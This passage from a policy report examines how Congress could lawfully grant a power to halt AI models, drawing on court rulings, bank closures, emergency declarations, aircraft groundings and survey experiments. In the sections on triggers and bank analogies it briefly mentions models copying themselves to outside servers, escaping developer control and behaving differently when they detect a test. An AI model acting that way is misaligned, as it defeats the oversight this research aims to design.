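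Gorsuch returned to the point when the Supreme Court decided the case in February 2026. He wrote that a private employer can simply withdraw authority from an agent who oversteps, but that Congress may find a lost power "almost impossible" to retrieve.

Because of the filibuster, most bills that delegate power already need 60 votes in the Senate rather than a bare majority, so taking the power back over a veto requires only seven more, or 67. In the House, delegating power takes 218 votes and overriding a veto takes 290.

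In *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026) reply that Congress has other ways to restrain a president. In 2011 Barack Obama signed limits he opposed on moving detainees out of Guantánamo Bay, because they were part of a bill that kept the government funded. In 2025 Donald Trump signed a defense bill that repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq, after more than two-thirds of each house had voted for the bill. The three also doubt that judges can predict whether Congress will have enough votes to take back a particular power.

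These examples are less reassuring for a halt order, because the Iraq authorizations lasted 34 and 23 years, while a developer can lose its customers in weeks. Congress's control of spending is also a weak tool, because the government spends little on a halt, even though the developer and its users lose a great deal. Congress could forbid agencies to spend money enforcing a particular order, but it would usually have to wait for the next funding bill.

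Diedrich proposes that courts consider how hard it would be for Congress to take a power back as one factor in deciding whether delegating it is constitutional. Under that approach, a halt power with automatic time limits would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one without them.

### A trigger in the wrong hands

A statute can also fail because Congress gives the power to trigger action to the wrong person. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a limit on the federal deficit that would fall each year and reach zero in 1991. If the projected deficit was too far above the limit, automatic spending cuts followed. The president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's auditing agency, reviewed their figures and issued a final report, and the president had to order the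 cuts it specified.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this procedure because only Congress could dismiss the comptroller general. The Court held that an officer who answers to Congress may not carry out the laws, and that deciding what a statute requires in a particular case is part of carrying it out. The Court considered it irrelevant that Congress had never dismissed a comptroller general.

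The legislators had prepared for the possibility that courts would reject the comptroller general's role. In that case, the two budget offices would report to a joint committee of Congress, which would have five days to turn their report into a resolution. The resolution would take effect only if both houses passed it and the president signed it. After the ruling, Congress voted to reaffirm that year's cuts of $11.7 billion. In 1987 it gave the comptroller general's role to the president's budget director.

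A statute that ordered a halt whenever a congressional research office certified that a model had copied itself would have the same defect, even if the test left little room for judgment. The office could still run the test and publish the result, as long as an executive official made the finding that triggers the halt. The 1985 fallback required a vote, which would be too slow for AI. A halt statute could instead pass the duty to a named cabinet secretary if a court rejected the first choice.

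### The president's power to dismiss officials

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had allowed Congress to bar the president from dismissing members of independent commissions except for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. The 1935 precedent would have supported one way to keep politics out of halts, which is to give the power to a commission whose members have that protection.

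President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025. He told her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which was not a ground for removal under the statute. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use it must answer to the president so that voters know whom to blame. The Court considered all of the FTC's work executive, including making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. Ordering a company to shut down a model would almost certainly be executive too.

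Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress and presidents had long agreed to shield some decisions from party politics. Her examples included nuclear energy and consumer product safety, both natural comparisons for AI.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may be an exception because of its history, which a new AI commission would not share. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss one of the bank's governors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that decision upheld the governors' legal protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

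Congress could still create a commission, but the president could dismiss members for ordering an unwelcome halt or for refusing to order one. The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's influence, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote that needs minority-party support. It warns that such rules may make an agency slow or unable to act. If a five-member AI commission needed three members for a quorum, a president could disable it by dismissing three and not replacing them. By the time of the *Slaughter* decision, the FTC had only two commissioners left. The statute could reduce the delay by letting the chair alone order a 72-hour halt and requiring a vote only to extend it.

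Gorsuch agreed with the decision but worried about its consequences. Congress had given agencies broad powers on the assumption that they would be fairly independent, and presidents now control those powers. He suggested that a business a president dislikes might survive an investigation by one agency but not pressure from several. An AI developer might accept a questionable halt order to avoid such pressure.

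### Dividing power within the executive

Even with the president in control, it matters which official Congress names. Froomkin argues in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive* that the nondelegation doctrine exists to stop lawmaking power from collecting in one place outside Congress, and that it should therefore encourage Congress to divide power among agencies with limited fields and required procedures. Under this approach, courts would first ask whether a statute gives power directly to the president and, if so, examine its limits more strictly.

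In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two sections of the National Industrial Recovery Act, both of which gave power to the president. Many of the broad delegations it later upheld gave power to agencies. This supports Froomkin's account, although the Court also upheld the tariff powers that Congress gave to presidents in 1890 and 1922.

Froomkin wrote before *Slaughter*, and the argument is weaker now that one president can direct almost all the agencies. But a president who wants a halt would still need the director to issue the order and defend the reasons for it. Federal law lets courts set aside an agency's arbitrary decisions, though the Supreme Court has held that the law does not cover the president's own. A developer will therefore have a better chance of getting a court to examine the evidence if the statute names the director instead of the president.

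### An industry-run regulator

Some people would give much of the work to a body outside the government. Supporters include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. In the version Morgan describes, AI developers would have to join and pay for the new body, which would examine models before release, monitor them afterwards and enforce its own binding rules. Developers could appeal to a government agency and then to a federal court.

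The two coal cases set most of the limits on such a body. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) recounts that the Court in *Carter Coal* rejected industry-set wages and hours as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because private businesses were governing their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court accepted boards of producers that only proposed prices to a federal commission. In the 2025 telephone case, it added that an agency's approval is enough "regardless of how freely given". An agency may therefore accept a private body's advice every time without making the arrangement unlawful.

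Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, objects that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint the officers who carry out federal law, and none of them appointed FINRA's officials. The best reply is that a body whose decisions need a federal agency's approval only gives advice, as the coal boards did.

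The coal and telephone rulings support that reply for rules an AI body might propose, but less clearly for enforcing them. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about a private authority that polices doping and safety in horse racing. The Fifth Circuit ruled against its enforcement powers because the authority could investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's prior approval. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law because government judges, and potentially the FTC, could review the penalties, and the FTC could tighten its supervision by rule. Requests for the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement were pending in September 2026.

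A halt is an especially hard case for the FINRA model because much of the damage to a developer happens before any appeal. It would be safer for the industry body to recommend a halt and a federal official to order it. Approval could take minutes if the official trusted the body's tests. But if officials approved every recommendation, the largest developers might in practice decide when to shut down a smaller competitor, which was the objection in *Carter Coal*.

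Making the body part of the government would avoid that objection. The Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government because Congress created it for public purposes and the government controls its board. But if Congress set up an AI regulator the same way, its leaders would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires and, after *Slaughter*, the president could probably remove them at will.

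### Checks that remain lawful

Congress can recover much of what it lost in *Chadha* by changing what happens when it does nothing. Under a 1974 trade law, a president may impose a temporary import surcharge for up to 150 days, and only Congress can extend it. A halt statute could let each order last fourteen days on the same terms. The table shows how many votes it would take to end an order that the president wants to keep, if every member votes:

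| Procedure | Votes needed to end the order | Lawful now? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by either house | 218 representatives or 51 senators | No |
| Veto by both houses | 218 representatives and 51 senators | No |
| New law passed over the president's veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | Yes |
| Automatic expiry unless Congress renews | 218 representatives or 51 senators voting against renewal | Yes |

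Automatic expiry gives either house roughly the power that the House used against Chadha, but it is lawful because the original statute, which a president signed, sets the end date. The statute should also forbid a second order on the same evidence. Otherwise the director could issue one on the fifteenth day, much as the Interior Department replaced its drilling halt in 2010.

If an order expires because Congress was too busy to renew it, a harmful model could return to service. A fast-track procedure can reduce this risk by limiting debate and guaranteeing a vote on renewal before the order expires. However, each house can change its own rules, so a majority could probably avoid a renewal vote. Fast-track votes to cancel an order are less useful, because the president can veto the result. Under Ackerman's proposal, each renewal would need a larger majority than the last, which would make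 it harder to win.

A renewal law that names one company's model may also be challenged as a bill of attainder. The Constitution forbids such laws, which punish particular people without a trial. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected this objection from Kaspersky, a Russian company whose software Congress had banned from federal computers, because Congress meant to protect the computers rather than punish the company. A renewal law would be more likely to survive the challenge if it described the danger and let the developer restore the model once it had fixed the problem.

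A required report can expose a weak justification for an order, though it cannot end the order. The commerce secretary must tell Congress in advance which questions will be on the census. During Trump's first term, Secretary Wilbur Ross reported that the Justice Department had requested a citizenship question to help it enforce voting rights. Evidence in a lawsuit showed that Ross's own department had prompted the request, and the administration failed to add the question, as Dreeben and colleagues recount. If the director had to send Congress the evidence for a halt within 48 hours, legislators and judges could likewise compare the stated reason with the record.

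A sunset on the power itself improves Congress's bargaining position. A president can veto a bill that narrows a permanent power and keep using that power, but a president who vetoes a narrower renewal of an expiring power loses it.

Expiry dates don't help if a president refuses to halt a dangerous model, and the president could dismiss a director who tried to halt it. Congress could make the halt mandatory. Federal courts can order an agency to do what a statute clearly requires, but even an urgent lawsuit may take days. The plaintiff would also first have to show that the agency's failure to act had harmed them or was about to.

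## How emergency and trigger statutes have worked outside AI

Since 1991, US federal law has required regulators to close a bank soon after its capital falls below a fixed level. Officials have more discretion under the emergency statutes behind most US sanctions, the laws that allow aircraft to be grounded, and the United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

Four cases can show that a design is workable and how it tends to fail, but not how often it fails. Failures also leave more evidence than successes, because nobody counts the times a bank raises money to stay clear of the trigger or a president decides that a problem is not an emergency.

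### Banks: a trigger that came too late

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after it paid everyone it owes. A bank with $100 million in assets and $92 million in debts has $8 million in capital. If its assets lose more than $8 million in value, its depositors, or the government fund that insures them, must cover the rest of the loss.

In the 1980s American regulators let many weak banks stay open. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital requirements. In about half the cases, regulators failed to get the bank to raise its capital or fix the underlying problem. They had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with bank managers. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act, and later that year Congress passed a law known as prompt corrective action.

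The law sorts banks into five tiers. This table uses two of the measures in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The risk-based ratio counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

| Tier | Risk-based capital | Capital as a share of average assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
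| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | or below 4% | No dividends, limited growth, a recovery plan within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | or below 3% | Limits on executive pay, and usually an order to raise capital |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Closure, usually within 90 days |

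Once a bank reaches the lowest capital tier, its regulator has 90 days to put it under outside control. The regulator can choose another course only if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees, and that decision expires after another 90 days. If the bank's average capital is still that low in the calendar quarter that starts 270 days after it reached the lowest tier, the regulator must close it. The only exception is for a solvent, improving bank that the heads of both agencies certify as viable. Officials therefore have to justify keeping a bank open, whereas before 1991 they were under pressure not to close one. In urgent cases the FDIC can order corrective steps without notice, and the order stays in force while the bank appeals.

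The law had its first real test in the financial crisis of 2008. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell into the bottom three tiers between January 2006 and September 2010. By then, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 30 had recovered. All 270 failures cost the fund money, although Congress had passed the law mainly to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets.

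Another 25 banks failed without activating the trigger, with a median loss of 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This comparison provides little evidence of whether the law was worth having, because both groups of banks operated under it and had reason to hold extra capital as a result.

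The trigger came late because capital is a lagging measure. When a builder stops repaying a loan, the bank may not record the full loss for months. At the start of 2008, troubled loans and foreclosed property made up 4.5 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.3 percent at healthy ones. Nearly half of the banks that tripped the trigger and failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

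Regulators usually knew about the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that the auditors reviewed, more than 80 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, typically for about 21 months. The rule worked too late, and although regulators had discretion to act sooner, in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the final days.

An earlier trigger would have caused more false alarms. The auditors built a statistical model that combined capital with profits, bad loans and other warning signs. In early 2008, the model's estimated chance of failure within a year averaged 20 percent for banks that later failed without tripping the legal trigger, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but if regulators had closed every bank with a 20 percent risk, they would have closed about four banks that would have survived the year for every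 one that would have failed. An early trigger is therefore better suited to a mild measure, such as a limit on growth, than to closure.

Regulators still valued the law, telling the auditors that it helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to leave them open, and that the 90-day period gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and offer more for it. A joint review by the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2011) and its counterparts at two other agencies found that regulators had applied the law properly but that its reliance on capital had limited its effect. The 1991 law seems to have overcome much of officials' unwillingness to close banks, but not to have ensured that they closed them in time.

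### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 showed that a bank can collapse while its capital is still well above the trigger. SVB's parent company ended 2022 with core capital equal to 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). A bank needs only 6.5 percent to qualify for the top capital tier.

SVB had taken in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, but accounting rules let the bank record most of them at roughly what it had paid. More than 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8 its parent announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42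 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). On March 10 they asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank.

A 90-day deadline is too slow for a bank run that lasts two days. California's regulator stopped the collapse with a discretionary power that did not depend on the capital tiers, which is a good reason to keep such a power alongside any automatic trigger.

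Earlier, however, supervisors had failed to use their discretion effectively. Examiners at the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, had raised concerns about the bank's access to cash and its risk management since 2018. They started work on an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and done too little about the ones they found. In Senate testimony, Kupiec (2023) argued that regulators already had ample power to fix the problems.

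The auditors want Congress to add triggers based on other signs of danger, such as interest-rate risk or poor management. FDIC officials saw advantages in this but cautioned that the warning signs from past crises may not fit the next one. As of February 2026 Congress had not acted, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its rules on when examiners should escalate a concern.

After SVB failed, the government also protected its uninsured depositors, using an exception for threats to the wider financial system. GAO recounts that the Treasury secretary invoked it on the recommendation of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The exception was designed to be hard to use, but officials used it within days. Customers of the next large bank may expect the same protection and take less care, which is the commitment problem that economists describe.

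A trigger for AI could lag in the same way. If a statute required a halt only after a model had caused a death or copied itself to an outside server, the model might already have been capable of either for months. A trigger based on tests of a model's abilities would give earlier warning, but such tests are less reliable than banks' financial reports. Banks report every quarter under common rules, and examiners can check the figures against actual loans. AI companies test for dangerous abilities in different ways, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

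### National emergencies that outlast their cause

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has almost no trigger, because it does not define an emergency. To declare one, the president sends a proclamation to Congress, publishes it and names the statutory powers he intends to use. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, explains that the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it by notice. IEEPA, the statute in the tariff case, also requires an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, but the president alone decides whether one exists.

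Presidents declared nearly 80 emergencies between 1981 and January 2025, or about seven per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. President Trump has declared them much faster in his second term. Many emergencies seem to continue indefinitely. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that 30 of the 51 emergencies declared by February 2019 were still in force at that time. By 2025, more than 40 were in force.

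The first 33 emergencies listed in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) were declared between November 1979 and September 14, 2001. Nine were still in force in June 2026, and one more has an unclear status because no president formally ended or renewed it. The median length of the other 32, including those still running, is about nine years so far. The oldest began ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and it is still in force even though the hostages came home in January 1981.

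A long emergency can be legitimate. Most of these declarations support sanctions on foreign governments, armed groups or traffickers, and sanctions may need to last as long as the conduct they punish. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* notes that Congress has often directed presidents to use IEEPA in this way. Congress has in effect accepted IEEPA as the ordinary law of sanctions, but it has never had to vote on whether each program should continue, because a president can renew a program by issuing a short notice.

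Export controls show how a president can use an emergency power to keep a policy in force after the law authorizing it expires. The Export Administration Act, which let the government restrict sales of sensitive technology, was temporary, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse. Each time, the president declared an emergency and maintained the controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Six of the first 33 emergencies were of this kind. The last began in August 2001, and Congress did not pass a permanent replacement for the Export Administration Act until 2018. The emergency continued after that, and the president renewed it again in August 2025.

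If Congress gave an AI halt power a two-year sunset and then let the power lapse, a president could try to order the same halt under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA covers only property and transactions in which foreigners have some interest, but most large AI developers have foreign customers. To make the sunset effective, Congress would have to state that no other emergency law authorizes the halt.

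### The failed attempt to end the border emergency

Before 2019, when presidents declared emergencies without invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, they were mostly responding to sudden events. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five of these declarations in four decades, for events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina.

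In February 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, less than the $5.7 billion he wanted. He signed the bill and declared an emergency that let him use another $3.6 billion from military construction. He told reporters, "I didn't need to do this," explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster.

Within a month, both houses voted to end the emergency, by 245 to 182 in the House of Representatives and 59 to 41 in the Senate, where twelve members of Trump's party joined the majority. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution in the fall, and Trump vetoed that too. The emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office in January 2021.

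The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, until the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes. Since then, only one resolution to end an emergency has become law. Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the Covid-19 emergency a month before he had planned to let it expire. *State of Emergency*, an article on the conservative news site Liberty Nation, cites a congressional report that counted 16 resolutions to end emergencies in all.

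Legislators have also neglected the checks they still have. The act requires each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but for forty years both houses ignored this requirement. To guarantee a fast vote, the act also requires a committee to report a resolution to end an emergency within fifteen calendar days. In March 2025 the House avoided that deadline for the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China by adopting a rule that no remaining day of the session would count as a calendar day.

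The annual renewal deadline has had little effect as well. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 without any sudden shortage, and he extended it a year later without further explanation, according to Lawfare. In 2018 an emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months because the renewal notice was late, but it continued after the president issued the notice in March.

This record is a strong argument against letting the official who issues a halt order also renew it. Congress might supervise AI halts more closely than sanctions, because halting a commercial model would harm an identifiable company with lawyers and customers, while many sanctions fall on foreigners whom few legislators want to help. But the border emergency also had determined opponents in both houses, and they failed to end it.

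### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The power to ground aircraft is closer to what most people have in mind for AI. The head of the FAA may issue an order immediately, without notice or a hearing, if he or she believes that an emergency threatens air safety and requires immediate action. A company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the court must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The statute sets no expiry date for the order.

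Even with such a broad power, the FAA was slow to use it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| November 7, 2018 | The FAA orders airlines to add emergency instructions for pilots |
| March 10, 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people |
| March 11, 2019 | China grounds the plane, and the FAA tells airlines it is still airworthy |
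| March 12, 2019 | Britain and the European Union ground it, and the FAA finds "no basis" to do so |
| March 13, 2019 | Canada grounds it, and the United States follows within hours |
| November 18, 2020 | The FAA lets it fly again after repairs |

The agency changed its mind when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways. By then most of the world had grounded the plane. Although the statute gives the decision to the FAA's administrator, Trump announced it himself. Boeing said it supported the order, so the episode doesn't show how the power would work against a manufacturer that resisted.

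The more serious delay came after the first crash. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the plane could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. As with the banks, officials had both a warning and the power to act on it, but the FAA decided that new instructions for pilots would be enough while Boeing rewrote the software. If the statute had required a grounding above a certain level of estimated risk, the FAA might have had to act three months before the second crash.

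The FAA moved faster in January 2024 than it had in 2019, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. It grounded 171 similar planes the next day and approved an inspection procedure less than three weeks later. It may have learned from 2019, but the missing panel was also easier to identify as the problem. Investigators of the two earlier crashes took much longer to work out that software had pushed each plane's nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

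The FAA's licensing system helped it carry out the grounding. Because the FAA must approve each design before airlines can use it and certify each plane, it already had engineers who knew the aircraft, records of who owned every plane, and legal authority over all of them. Licensing also made it possible to end the grounding safely. The FAA specified new software, wiring changes and pilot training, and its own inspectors checked the planes built during the grounding one at a time. An official who halted an AI model without a licensing system would have to work out the conditions for its return during the crisis.

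But licensing had failed to keep the plane out of service. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software involved in both crashes. An agency that has approved a product may also be reluctant to withdraw it, because that suggests the approval was a mistake. Nobody can tell how much this affected the FAA's decision in March 2019, though regulators who had relied on its approval grounded the plane before it did.

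Grounding a plane may also cause less disruption than halting a widely used AI model. Southwest, the largest American operator of the 737 MAX, had 34 of them in a fleet of about 750 and could put many of its passengers on other planes. Many users of an AI model couldn't switch so easily. A grounded plane is also safe as long as it stays on the ground, while a halted model may still be unsafe.

### The British statute that ministers avoided

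The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers wider powers than any of these American laws but limits them more tightly. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy. The act doesn't mention AI, but its definition would cover an AI system shutting down power stations.

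Ministers must also believe that new rules are necessary to deal with the emergency, that the need is urgent, and that existing law may not be good enough. Under the act, they can skip checking existing law if doing so would risk serious delay. The monarch then makes emergency regulations on the government's advice, or a senior minister makes them if that would take too long.

The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including seizing property and banning travel, but courts can strike them down. They must be in proportion to the emergency, and they cannot ban strikes, force people into the armed forces or alter the Human Rights Act.

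Ministers must present the regulations to Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them, and if Parliament is on a break, it must return within days. Both houses acting together can also amend or cancel them. Even with approval, the regulations end after 30 days. Ministers can make new ones but must meet every test again and win another vote.

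As written, the 2004 act is close to an ideal emergency statute. The government did not use it for the Covid-19 pandemic, though the pandemic looked like the case it was written for. Ministers instead introduced a separate Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020, which became law six days later. For the lockdown in England, they used a 1984 public health statute. Regulations under that statute took effect on March 26 and made it a crime to leave home without a reasonable excuse. The statute gave Parliament 28 days to approve the regulations, not counting its long breaks, and the House of Commons did not debate them until May 4, more than five weeks after they took effect. Under the 2004 act, they would have lapsed unless both houses had approved them within seven days of receiving them.

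Jacob Rees-Mogg, the minister in charge of government business in the Commons, said that ministers had known about the virus too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the act. This reading is plausible, since a government with time to pass a new law can hardly claim that legislating would take too long. Critics replied that ministers could have used the act for a few weeks while Parliament examined the new bill properly. Some suspected that ministers wanted to avoid the monthly votes. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the 1984 statute did authorize the lockdown, so the government's choice was lawful whatever its motive.

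The pandemic therefore never tested the act's limits, and there is no evidence of how Parliament would use its votes. When two laws cover the same crisis, ministers can choose the one with weaker checks. Likewise, a president who disliked a fourteen-day limit in an American halt statute could use IEEPA instead, unless Congress had prevented it.

### How far the four cases carry over

| | Bank closures | National emergencies | Aircraft groundings | UK emergency regulations |
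|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capital below fixed ratios | President's finding of an emergency, plus a foreign threat under IEEPA | Administrator's opinion that air safety requires immediate action | Threat of serious damage, urgency, and gaps in existing law |
| Decision-maker | Bank's regulator, with the FDIC | President | Head of the FAA | Ministers |
| Time limit | 90 days to close the bank, with limited extensions | One year, renewable without limit | None | 30 days, or 7 without Parliament's approval |
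| Review | Appeal while orders stay in force | Courts, or a law passed over a veto | Federal appeals court | Both houses of Parliament, and courts |
| Record | Forced closures, but too late to prevent losses | Many emergencies lasted decades | Slow in 2019, fast in 2024 | Ministers did not use it for Covid-19 |

The aviation power is the best guide of the four for stopping one AI model, because it lets an expert agency act against a single product on incomplete evidence, but it has no time limits. The British act has the best time limits, but British ministers usually have a majority in the Commons and can expect to win the vote. An American president often faces a hostile Congress, which might let a necessary halt expire.

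The bank law is the closest model for a mandated halt, but it depends on a long record of failures, which AI lacks. The auditors could test other warning signs against 295 failed banks. Lawmakers who want a trigger for models that escape their developers' control have only a handful of incidents to learn from, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

A short record can make a bad trigger look good. Suppose a proposed trigger would have caught all ten known incidents. A trigger that misses a quarter of all incidents still has about a 6 percent chance of catching ten in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), so the perfect score wouldn't rule out a miss rate that high. A perfect score on 295 incidents would make even a 1 percent miss rate unlikely (0.99²⁹⁵ ≈ 0.052). Both calculations assume that future incidents resemble past ones, which is doubtful for AI and, as Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed,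 was not true even of banks.

One provision of the bank law would help build such a record. If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must find out why and review how the regulator supervised the bank. An AI statute could require the same review after every halt and after every serious incident in which nobody ordered a halt. Because a model leaves no physical wreckage to examine, the statute would also have to make developers keep the logs that investigators need.

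## Surveys: whether people see authorized action as more legitimate

When Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall in 2019, he relied on statutes that Congress had passed decades earlier. An ordinary poll couldn't show whether those statutes made his decision more acceptable, because nobody could observe how people would have reacted without them. Survey experiments avoid this problem by describing the same action to randomly assigned groups and changing one detail, such as whether Congress voted for it. Any difference in the answers beyond chance then comes from that detail.

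The experiments described here produced conflicting results. They test related cases, but none tests the one that matters most for an AI halt, an order issued under a statute that Congress passed beforehand.

### Acting alone or through Congress

In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), Reeves and Rogowski gave about 1,700 American adults short descriptions of three invented presidential candidates. One wanted to let doctors in veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, another wanted tax breaks for corporations, and the third wanted to send more troops to Eastern Europe. Some respondents read that the candidate would "work with Congress to pass a bill". Others read that he would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency", and a control group read nothing about his method.

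Compared with passing a bill, acting alone reduced support for the marijuana candidate by 12 percentage points and for the tax candidate by 9. The 3-point drop for the troops candidate could be due to chance. Approval of how the candidates handled these issues fell by 19, 12 and 6 points, respectively. Respondents were roughly 20 to 25 points less likely to say that a candidate who acted alone respected the rule of law. The penalty was generally largest among people who agreed with the policy, since its opponents disliked the candidate either way.

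These results favor pre-authorization if people see issuing an order under a statute as acting with Congress. But the candidates had no stated party, and voters almost always know the party of a president they are judging.

Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, ran five experiments in nationally representative surveys and found much less concern about whether a president acts through legislation or alone. They summarize several in *When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns* (2016). In one, half the respondents read that Barack Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation, and the other half read that he was doing it by acting alone. Support was 73 percent for legislation and 71 percent for acting alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Republicans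 liked the plan much less than Democrats did, but the method made no difference to either party. A similar experiment on immigration had the same result.

Another of their experiments asked whether presidents should sometimes bypass Congress by executive order. Half the respondents first read that Obama had done so because Congress was gridlocked. Democrats strongly supported the practice and Republicans almost uniformly opposed it, with or without this explanation. The explanation increased support only among independents.

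Both pairs of researchers may be right. When people judge a real president, party loyalty can outweigh their concern about procedure. In *Unilateral powers, public opinion, and the presidency*, Reeves and Rogowski report four national surveys in which support for unilateral powers was low and depended on both approval of the president and belief in the rule of law. They also suspect that presidents avoid acting alone where the backlash would be worst, so experiments based on real actions may miss the largest penalties.

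People don't necessarily approve of a president acting alone when Congress is gridlocked, either. *Unilateral Inaction* (Reeves and Rogowski, 2022) reports experiments on three policy areas in which people rated presidents lower for acting alone than for accepting the status quo, even when they shared the president's aims. The result may not hold for an order to halt an AI model, because leaving a dangerous model running could be much worse than leaving a tax rate unchanged.

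A statute might also help indirectly by limiting what a president's opponents can credibly claim. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) found in another five experiments that objections from members of Congress reduced support for unilateral action. If Congress had clearly granted the authority to halt a model, members would find it harder to say that the president lacked it. But they could still call the halt a mistake, and objections to the policy also reduced support in the experiments.

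### A test during an emergency

Most of these studies took place in ordinary times, but Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, surveyed more than 8,000 American adults online on March 30, 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 lockdowns. They asked about eleven possible responses to the pandemic, from interest-free business loans to a delay of the November election. Half the respondents read that "President Trump signed an executive order", and the others read that "President Trump and Republicans in Congress passed a law".

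Support for a policy was almost the same whether it was made by executive order or by law. For nine of the eleven policies, the gap in support was too small to distinguish from zero. The largest gap was 5 points in favor of the executive order, on a plan to make private companies produce medical supplies. People in counties with more cases didn't react differently, and Democrats were no less supportive of the order than of the law.

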